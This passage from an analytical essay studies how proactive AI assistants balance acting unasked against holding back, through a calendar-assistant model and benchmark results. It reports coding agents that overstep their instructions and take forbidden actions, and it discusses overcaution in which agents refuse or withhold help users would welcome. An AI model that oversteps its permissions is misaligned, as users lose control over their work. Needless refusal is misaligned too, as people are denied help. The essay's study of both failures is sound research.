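The opportunity cost is therefore larger than what a better rule for moving meetings could recover, which depends on whether the assistant can tell the clashes apart. Suppose the 800 clashes were evenly divided between team and client meetings, and users welcomed 18 of 20 team meeting probes but only 6 of 20 client meeting probes. Holding back at the 400 team meeting clashes would lose about 360 units, while moving those meetings would lose about 160. At the client meeting clashes, holding back would lose about 120 units and moving would lose about 1,120. Moving only the team meetings would recover about 200 of the 480 units lost by always holding back. The developers would need more probes before changing the rule,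 since 18 out of 20 is compatible with a welcome rate between about 70% and 97%.

The running example sets c_u at 1 unit, but a real company would have to estimate it. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) calls the cost of a rejection "unknowable" when its outcome is not observed, and gives every rejection a reward of zero. A lender's gains and losses are fairly clear, but it is harder to put a number on what owning a home would have meant to the applicant. A company could time how long users take to resolve a clash themselves, but this would leave out the user who sat through the wrong meeting.

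Even completed work is hard to value. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated what each session's work would have cost on a freelance marketplace. Anthropic calls these prices coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time. It couldn't observe what happened to the work afterwards, so it judged success from the transcripts, which isn't possible for help that an assistant never gave.

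c_u can easily be more uncertain than the number of missed moves. If c_u, the average loss from a missed move, could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2 units, the opportunity cost could range from 180 to 1,200 units. c_u also affects what the assistant should have done. At a welcome rate of 60%, moving all 800 meetings is better than leaving them alone once c_u exceeds about 2.7 units.

### What evaluations count

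Researchers often evaluate proactive assistants by precision, recall and false-alarm rate, as in the tests of the desktop assistant Coco. Precision is the same as the acceptance rate, and is the only one of the three that a company can calculate from its log. Recall requires the number of moves that users would have welcomed, and the false-alarm rate requires the number that they would not have, in both cases including moves the assistant never made.

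| Measure | Calculation | From the log alone | After 40 random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 180 / 200 | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 180 / all welcome moves | 18% to 100% | 23% to 33% |
| False-alarm rate | 20 / all unwelcome moves | 2% to 100% | 4% to 9% |

A benchmark can report all three if someone has labelled every case in advance. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) did this for shopping agents in *Preference Is Not Permission*. They asked 15 people to imagine being a particular shopper and choose the most an agent should do on its own: not buy, ask for confirmation, or buy automatically. The annotators gave 1,110 labels to 270 cases, which varied in features such as whether the shopper could return the item and whether the product information settled a known concern.

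Shimizu and colleagues number the three levels in order and write a for the agent's choice and h for the person's limit. Overreach is the average of max(0, a − h), and *overcaution*, their term for underreach, is the average of max(0, h − a). Suppose four people judge a purchase. One would not allow it, two want the agent to ask first, and one would let the agent buy. An agent that buys has an overreach of (2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1 and an overcaution of 0. An agent that asks scores 0.25 on both. Levels too high and levels too low count equally in these scores, but developers could weight them by c_o and c_u.

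The researchers tested 16 language models with five standing instructions, from very cautious to very permissive. Under the most permissive one, the models with the least overreach had the most overcaution, up to 0.61. Several others had overreach above 0.85 and overcaution of at most 0.12. Both scores were also needed to compare two remedies for purchases made without enough product information. The most cautious instruction eliminated these purchases, as did a second model that checked each purchase before it went through, but overcaution was 0.67 with the instruction and only 0.03 with the checker. The checker's task was easy because it judged exactly the feature that the researchers had varied.

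Some benchmarks for coding agents score only overreach. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some important passwords. A run counts as overeager if the agent does anything on a list of forbidden actions, whether or not it completes the task. An agent that did nothing would have a perfect overeager rate of zero. Three of the four products tested had rates between 5.4% and 27.7%, depending on the underlying model. The fourth, OpenHands, stops to ask before continuing and had rates between 0.2% and 4.5%. This is good evidence that asking prevents overreach, but the rate doesn't measure how many of the questions users would have found unnecessary.

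Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, come closer to measuring both overreach and underreach. They wrote 2,208 instructions for software operations, many of them vague about what to change or how far to go. For each run, they recorded whether the agent took the intended safe action, changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary. If the agent did not act, they recorded whether it asked for clarification, refused or put the task off. When agents acted, they crossed at least one boundary in 56% to 68% of runs. Because every instruction has a correct action, the benchmark can measure how often agents fail to take it. But not acting isn't always underreach, because after a vague instruction the user may want the agent to ask a question.

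Agents may also behave unusually in artificial tasks if they recognise a test. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) therefore cut real coding sessions partway through and had a language model continue them in the user's role. Other models then judged how far the agent went beyond its instructions and how serious the consequences were. In one scenario, the simulated user only asks questions, such as why some code is slow, and any change the agent makes counts against it, even though some real users would be pleased to find the code already fixed.

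| Evaluation | Counts overreach | Counts underreach | Who decides what the user would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shimizu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | People playing the shopper |
| Qu and colleagues | Yes | No | Rules written in advance |
| Ji and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Rules written in advance |
| Lim and Neo | Yes | No | Language models |

### How far to trust the labels

None of these four evaluations uses the judgment of the person whose work is at stake. Written rules at least give consistent results. When Qu and colleagues had 50 runs labelled again, the agreement was 0.73 (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the labels covered whether an agent had crossed a boundary that the researchers had already set.

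When Shimizu and colleagues asked people where the boundary should be, agreement was much lower, only about 0.25 on a similar scale. Even when the item suited the shopper, was returnable and had a normal price, 37 of 63 labels were against buying it automatically. To test whether people disagreed because they answered carelessly or because they wanted different things, the researchers trained a simple model on some of each person's labels and tested it on their other labels. It was right 72% of the time for the median person. A model trained on everyone else's labels was right only 30% to 68% of the time, depending on the person.

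This suggests that much of the disagreement reflects real differences between people. If so, the average overcaution measured by a benchmark may be a poor guide to how much help any one user is missing. But nobody in the study judged the same case twice, so it is unclear how stable the individual answers were. The annotators were also deciding for an imaginary shopper, so their own money was not at stake.

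Labels from real use avoid this problem but bring back the problem of selective labels. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test set of 52 overeager actions from employees' own sessions, which an employee had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterwards. The set is small because Claude first had to attempt something dangerous in a real session. No such method could collect examples of underreach, because there is no action to refuse or flag.

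### What Claude Code's approval rates show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act. An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. These approvals are weak evidence that users would welcome much more initiative.

An approval rate covers only the actions that Claude proposed. Many of these are routine steps in a task the user requested, so they aren't initiative. The published figures also don't include how often Claude could have suggested something more and didn't. Without that number, we can't calculate bounds like the calendar assistant's 18% and 98%. As with the more active calendar assistant, users may also like the next 300 actions less than the previous 200.

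Users also approve things they don't want. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users.

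A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that users approve every action they welcome, and that they approve unwelcome actions as often as the testers approved the dangerous command, which was 86.4% of the time. If s is the share of proposed actions that users welcome, the approval rate is

s + (1 − s) × 0.864.

For this to equal 97%, s must be about 0.78, so on these assumptions a 97% approval rate is compatible with a welcome rate just below the calendar assistant's threshold of 0.8. An approval rate of 93% would imply a welcome rate of only about 48%. Real users may well be more attentive than this, but the calculation shows that approvals are weak evidence that help was welcome if people give them almost automatically.

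Users are more selective about larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A rejected plan doesn't necessarily mean Claude was too ambitious, since the user may have wanted a different approach or even a bolder one.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic sees this as a gradual build-up of trust, but notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have switched to the setting they preferred. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who chose to keep using the product. And once users turn off the approval prompts, they no longer contribute to the approval rate,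 so it increasingly reflects people who still want to check.

Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users wanted to take the next step themselves. Counting every interruption as overreach would therefore be a mistake. Anthropic suggests that experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary instead of approving each action. If so, a user can interrupt more and still want more initiative.

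Anthropic reports that, among business customers, people who adopted auto mode, which gives the assistant more autonomy by replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, submitted about 25% more code changes for review. But these users chose to switch, and they may already have been more productive or had tasks that suited auto mode. Randomly assigning the mode would separate its effect from these differences, but an increase in code changes would still not show whether users welcomed each unrequested step.

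The study of autonomy also concludes that models can handle more independence than they exercise in practice. This is a claim about ability, which doesn't show whether users would welcome that independence. For example, an assistant may be able to reschedule a meeting that its user doesn't want moved.

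## When continued restraint is justified

An assistant that never moves a meeting may be stuck with too low an estimate of how much the user would welcome it, or it may be right to hold back because a test would probably do the user more harm than good. Its log looks the same in both cases, so developers have to work out how valuable a test would be.

### The worth of a probe

Suppose a user either always welcomes a kind of initiative or never does, so one probe reveals which. Let p be the assistant's estimate of the chance that the user always welcomes it, and let N be the number of remaining occasions, including this one.

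If the assistant holds back on all N occasions, it loses N × c_u with an "always" user and nothing with a "never" user, so its expected loss is p × N × c_u. If it probes now, it loses nothing with an "always" user and keeps acting. With a "never" user it loses c_o once and then holds back. Its expected loss is (1 − p) × c_o. Probing is better when

(1 − p) × c_o < p × N × c_u,

and rearranging this gives

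p > c_o / (c_o + N × c_u).

For a single occasion, this is the ordinary action threshold. The threshold falls as N grows, because the assistant can use the answer more often.

| Loss from an unwelcome act | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 units | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

An assistant that puts the chance of "always" at 0.3 is stuck if it has 100 clashes ahead and holds back at all of them. With four ahead, the threshold is 0.5, so it is right to hold back. If a probe is worthwhile at all, it is most worthwhile at the start, because every clash the assistant lets pass reduces N.

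Some designs derive a threshold from the two losses, c_o and c_u, without considering future interactions. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has an agent intervene when the chance that the user accepts is at least c_o / (c_o + n × c_u), where n is the chance that the user needs help. If c_o is 4 and c_u is 1, the threshold is 0.8 when the need is certain and 0.89 when its chance is 50%. With these losses, it never falls below 0.8, however long the agent will work for the user. On a benchmark of 233 recorded sequences of events, about 23% of the agent's offers were unwanted, compared with about 50% for an earlier system, and it still caught 99% of the needs. But the agent doesn't learn about individual users in this benchmark, so the benchmark can't measure what a user loses when an agent never tests a low estimate of their willingness to accept help.

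### Acts that the user cannot undo

The threshold for a probe reaches one half when N equals c_o / c_u. For moving a meeting, N is then four clashes. For an act that loses 1,000 units, such as sending a client an email that ends a contract, N is 1,000 occasions, or almost ten years at two a week. So an assistant can reasonably test a reversible step early, even if there is only a small chance that the user wants it, but the prospect of many future occasions does little to justify testing an irreversible one.

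Even 0.91 may be too low for such an act, because an average counts one loss of 1,000 units the same as 250 unwelcome meeting moves, although the user may not recover from the large one. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that sets out a general decision framework, therefore adds a hard limit that allows an action only if the probability of a severe loss is below some small number. If that number is 1% and every unwelcome email would be a severe loss, the assistant needs to be more than 99% sure that the email is welcome, whatever the value of N.

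Tang and colleagues separate permission into tiers for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, messaging other people, and making irreversible commitments. An assistant could draft an email and leave it unsent, and little harm would follow if the user deleted it.

### When a refusal leads the user to switch initiative off

The formula counts only the loss c_o from a refused probe and treats everything else as unchanged. But an annoyed user may switch off all initiative, including the steps they liked, and then the assistant learns nothing more. If d is the chance of this after a refusal, and V is the value to the user of the other help that would stop, the expected loss from a refused probe is c_o + d × V. With d at 10% and V at 200 units, this loss is 24 units, and the threshold for 100 occasions rises from 0.04 to 24/124, or about 0.19.

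*Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) first studies a model in which a platform chooses how far to go at each step, for instance how many newsletters to send. Each user has a hidden limit, and exceeding it once always ends the relationship. Johari and Schmit prove that the platform should pick one level and stay there rather than climb gradually as on the ladder of initiative.

To see why, suppose the best plan started at level 2 and then moved to level 3. Users with a limit below 2 would leave whether the platform started at level 2 or level 3. The plan already risks losing the other users at level 3, so the platform gains nothing by waiting a step. Actively learning a user's limit has no value here, because the user leaves as soon as the platform crosses it. If limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the platform's reward equals the level it chooses, a level of 0.5 maximises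 that reward. Half of the users leave at once, and a user with a limit of 0.9 stays at 0.5 permanently. Developers who also counted the harm to those who left would choose a lower level.

If users sometimes stay after an overstep, testing their limits becomes worthwhile again. The best policy narrows down a user's limit for a while, then settles on a fixed level of initiative before it has found the limit, which is another case of incomplete learning. *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback* (2021) uses a related model in which each user has a patience budget that shrinks by one with each overstep until the user leaves. A test that made sense in the first week may be too risky after two oversteps.

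Users can also keep using an assistant but stop paying attention to its advice. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) simulate people who become 30% less likely to follow advice each time they get advice they didn't need. After three unneeded pieces of advice in a row, the chance that they follow the next falls from 100% to about 34%. An assistant that chose when to give advice led to 86.6% correct decisions, slightly more than the 83.6% for one that always gave advice and far more than the 65.1% for one that never did. But the advice in this model is always correct, and Steyvers and Mayer have not yet tested their assumptions about attention on real people.

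Developers could reduce d by making initiative hard to switch off. *Imposing AI* (2025) describes applications that let users dismiss an AI feature only "for the moment", and a Google Play setting that doesn't turn one off permanently. With a lower d, more probes would pass the formula's test even though users would dislike them just as much, so the formula is a fair guide only if users can easily refuse.

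### Unclear reactions and changing tolerance

One probe is rarely enough to learn whether a user welcomes initiative. In *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a study of a daily planning agent, participants left the agent's last message unanswered in 109 of 336 conversations (32.4%), perhaps sometimes because they weren't paying attention. If only a share k of moves gets a clear reaction, the assistant needs about 1/k moves to identify a "never" user, and loses c_o / k instead of c_o. If k is 0.25, the threshold for 100 occasions rises from 0.04 to 16/116, or about 0.14.

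A clear refusal can mislead too, because the user may object to something other than the initiative. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), ten players tried an AI helper for a game, and four complained that it interrupted them. They rarely objected to the content of its help, and several liked its explanations when they had asked for them. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, only 27% of participants rated an assistant's suggestions as reliable. A programmer who rejects a suggestion may welcome the initiative but doubt the code.

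Suppose the assistant starts with p = 0.5, and an "always" user refuses 5% of moves by mistake. After one refusal, the chance that the user is an "always" user is 0.025/0.525, or about 0.048. With 99 occasions left, this is slightly above the threshold of about 0.04, so a second probe is worthwhile. After a second refusal, the chance falls to about 0.0025, and the assistant should stop. This calculation assumes the two refusals are independent, so the assistant should wait a while before the second probe.

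Refusals also lose force with time, because people change. Tang and colleagues warn that an agent's long-term memory may preserve goals that the user no longer has. Suppose a user who refuses moves now will come to welcome them after 100 clashes on average, or about a year. If the assistant probes once every m clashes, it makes about 100/m unwelcome probes before the change, at 4 units each. It then misses about m/2 welcome moves before it discovers the change. The total,

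400/m + m/2,

is smallest at m = √800, or about 28. The assistant should therefore try again roughly every 14 weeks, and this loses the user about 28 units for each such change. An assistant that treats the first refusal as permanent loses 1 unit at every clash after the change.

For an act that loses 1,000 units, the same rate of change doesn't justify another attempt on any of the next 300 occasions. By the time the user has probably changed, too few occasions remain for the benefits to outweigh the risk. An assistant is therefore right never to repeat such a test, even though its information is years old.

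### When unrequested help is itself a harm

The argument so far assumes that a welcome move does the user no harm. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) report experiments suggesting that unrequested help can itself do some harm, because it may make people feel less competent. They measured this *self-threat* with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

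In the first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Each read one of four versions, in which either ChatGPT or a colleague helped, either on request or unasked. The preregistered second experiment had 571 participants and involved an AI tool inside PowerPoint that helped on request, offered to help, or produced a draft without asking.

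| AI help in the story | Self-threat | Willingness to accept | Likelihood of future use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: requested | 2.37 | 5.43 | 66.1 |
| Study 1: unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 | 57.2 |
| Study 2: requested | 2.47 | 5.38 | 58.7 |
| Study 2: offered | 2.93 | 4.88 | 51.5 |
| Study 2: done without asking | 2.84 | 5.08 | 55.6 |

Unrequested help was more threatening in both of Harari and Amir's experiments, but the effect was small for AI. In the first experiment, whether people had asked for help accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in threat for the colleague (partial eta squared 0.069) and less than 1% for ChatGPT (0.008). One reason for the gap is that ChatGPT was already more threatening than the colleague when people had asked for help. In the second experiment, differences among the three kinds of help accounted for about 2% of the variation.

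There was no statistically significant difference in how threatening an offer and a finished draft were. This doesn't prove that the two are equal, but there was no sign that asking first helped.

Participants who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or use the tool again. Harari and Amir conclude that threat explains part of the lower willingness. That conclusion is less secure than the main result, because they randomly assigned the kind of help but only measured threat. Participants also read about one imagined event and reported what they intended to do. Real users who have already benefited from an assistant might react differently.

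To include this in the formula, suppose every unrequested move loses the user s units, even if they welcome it. The threshold becomes

(c_o + s) / (c_o + s + N × (c_u − s)).

If s is 0.2, the threshold for 100 occasions rises only from 0.04 to 0.05. But if s is as large as c_u, a welcome move gives the user no net benefit, and no number of future occasions can justify a probe. This might be true of someone who takes pride in running their own calendar.

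### The objection from consent

With 100 clashes ahead, the formula justifies a probe even if the assistant is 95% sure that the user doesn't want the meeting moved. Many people would call that probe wrong, whatever it gains on average. The user never agreed to have their limits tested, and the assistant is acting on something that belongs to them. The average also combines two types of user. All the later benefit goes to "always" users, while "never" users lose 4 units and get nothing in return.

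Bird, Barocas and colleagues, in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, note that experiments on computer users are old, but that autonomous experiments by systems raise unanswered ethical questions. Some developers have run such experiments without specific consent. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a system that learned from live users how a social network should respond to abuse. Its developers argued that people who knew about the study might behave differently, and that those who consented might be unrepresentative. Reviewers accepted the network's terms of service as sufficient transparency.

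The first of these arguments also applies to calendars, since a user who expects a test may react differently to it. But a calendar assistant can ask the user it would be testing, whereas the network had to deal with suspected abusers it couldn't identify in advance.

Holding back also imposes losses on a user who never agreed to them. This is a better argument for requiring a justification for restraint than for accepting secret tests. Someone who leaves a meeting alone hasn't interfered with it, and most people judge interference more harshly than a failure to help.

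Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, ask how much a recommendation system can experiment if it must act in each person's interest. Under the strictest standard, the system may recommend only what looks best at that moment, and they note that it then rarely learns anything. They propose a weaker standard, *ex-ante individual rationality*, which lets the system choose at random between options if the expected result is at least as good as what the person would get without the system.

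At an estimate of 0.75, moving a meeting is 0.25 units worse than holding back, so no random mix of moving and holding back meets this standard. Asking has a loss of 0.4 units, which is 0.35 units better than holding back. A mix that moves the meeting 58% of the time and otherwise asks would just meet the standard. This protects the user on average, but the assistant may still move the meeting on a day when the user didn't want it moved.

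Each person in that model appears only once and never benefits from what the system learns from them. A calendar user returns and can benefit, which makes a probe easier to defend, provided that N counts only that user's own occasions. If a company counted 100,000 occasions across all its users, assuming that one person's reaction applied to everyone, the threshold would fall to 0.00004. The company could then justify testing almost anyone for the benefit of others.

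### Asking, reversible offers and a testing budget

The simplest reply to the objection is that the assistant can ask first. In the always-or-never case, an honest answer settles the question at a loss of 0.4 units, while a probe has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 4. Asking is therefore better than probing whenever p is below 0.9, or below 0.9996 if an unwelcome act would lose 1,000 units. It is also better than holding back permanently whenever p × N is above 0.4, which for 100 occasions means any p above 0.004. An assistant that can get a reliable answer at so small a loss has almost no reason to test a user secretly.

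But the user didn't request the question either, and Harari and Amir found no benefit from offering help before acting. Participants in *ProAgent* (2025) often saw general questions about whether they needed help as unnecessary interruptions, and preferred concrete information such as arrival times. People may also refuse something they would have welcomed once it was done, much as participants in Yan's study authorised less in advance than they later approved.

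The assistant could instead test with reversible offers, such as a new time that takes effect only if the user clicks on it. This reduces c_o, and users can find such offers acceptable. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), an AI offered people choices about their content feed after they had scrolled past about 20 items, and nothing changed until they clicked. Participants rated the acceptability of its initiative 5.61 out of 7 and felt no less in control than people who started the conversation themselves. In an earlier part of the study, however, two participants compared a more eager version to "someone looking over my shoulder".

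Users can easily ignore an offer, which limits the harm it does but also how much the assistant learns from their response. Writers in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) ignored suggestions when they already knew what to write. An accepted offer also doesn't show that the user would welcome the same step if the assistant took it without asking. And moving a rescheduled meeting back doesn't fully restore the earlier situation if five colleagues have already received the new time.

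Third, the user could set a testing budget, such as three unrequested moves a month, none involving clients. The user then consents to the practice without approving each test, and can lose at most 12 units a month. Participants in the writing study configured their AI partners in advance, which suggests that people can plan in this way. Tang and colleagues include similar budgets for interruptions, questions and loss of privacy.

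A user may set the testing budget to zero without knowing what help they would miss. The assistant should respect that choice, but it will then get no evidence from tests that might have changed the user's mind. Many users may never change the setting, so the developers' default determines how much testing they get. The user also cannot consent on behalf of colleagues whose meetings the assistant moves.

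### Preference and permission

Even if an assistant knew exactly what a user wants, it could still lack permission to do it. In Tang and colleagues' framework, the agent's *belief* about what the user probably wants changes with every acceptance, refusal or correction. A separate *permission ledger* records what the user has authorised, for which purpose and until when, and it changes only when the user verifiably grants, alters or withdraws consent. If a user has accepted 50 suggested moves, the assistant can be confident that they like such moves, but it still has no permission to make one unasked.

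For an assistant that has to decide about a reversible move, the distinction works out as follows.

| What the assistant believes | Permission in the ledger | No permission in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate above the action threshold | Move the meeting | Ask for permission |
| Estimate lower, but high enough for a probe to pay | Ask, or probe within the user's budget | Ask for permission, or hold back |
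| Estimate too low for a probe to pay | Hold back | Hold back |

In this framework, the assistant needs permission to act, however large the expected benefit. This answers much of the consent objection, because the assistant never treats a high estimate as permission. Tang and colleagues would also allow deliberate exploration only where it meets ethical and safety conditions. They present the framework as a way to analyse such agents, and have not tested whether users are better off with it.

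The framework doesn't determine how broad a permission should be. "You may move my meetings" covers both a team lunch and a board meeting, but if each kind of meeting needs its own permission, the assistant has to ask more questions. A user's preference can also change after they grant a permission, so an expiry date protects them just as renewed testing protects them from an outdated refusal.

A ledger can produce a similar loop. If the assistant never moves a meeting without permission, and asks for permission only when it is already confident that the user wants the move, a low estimate of how likely the user is to want it will keep the ledger empty. But one well-timed question is enough to break this loop, and the assistant can ask it without moving a meeting first.
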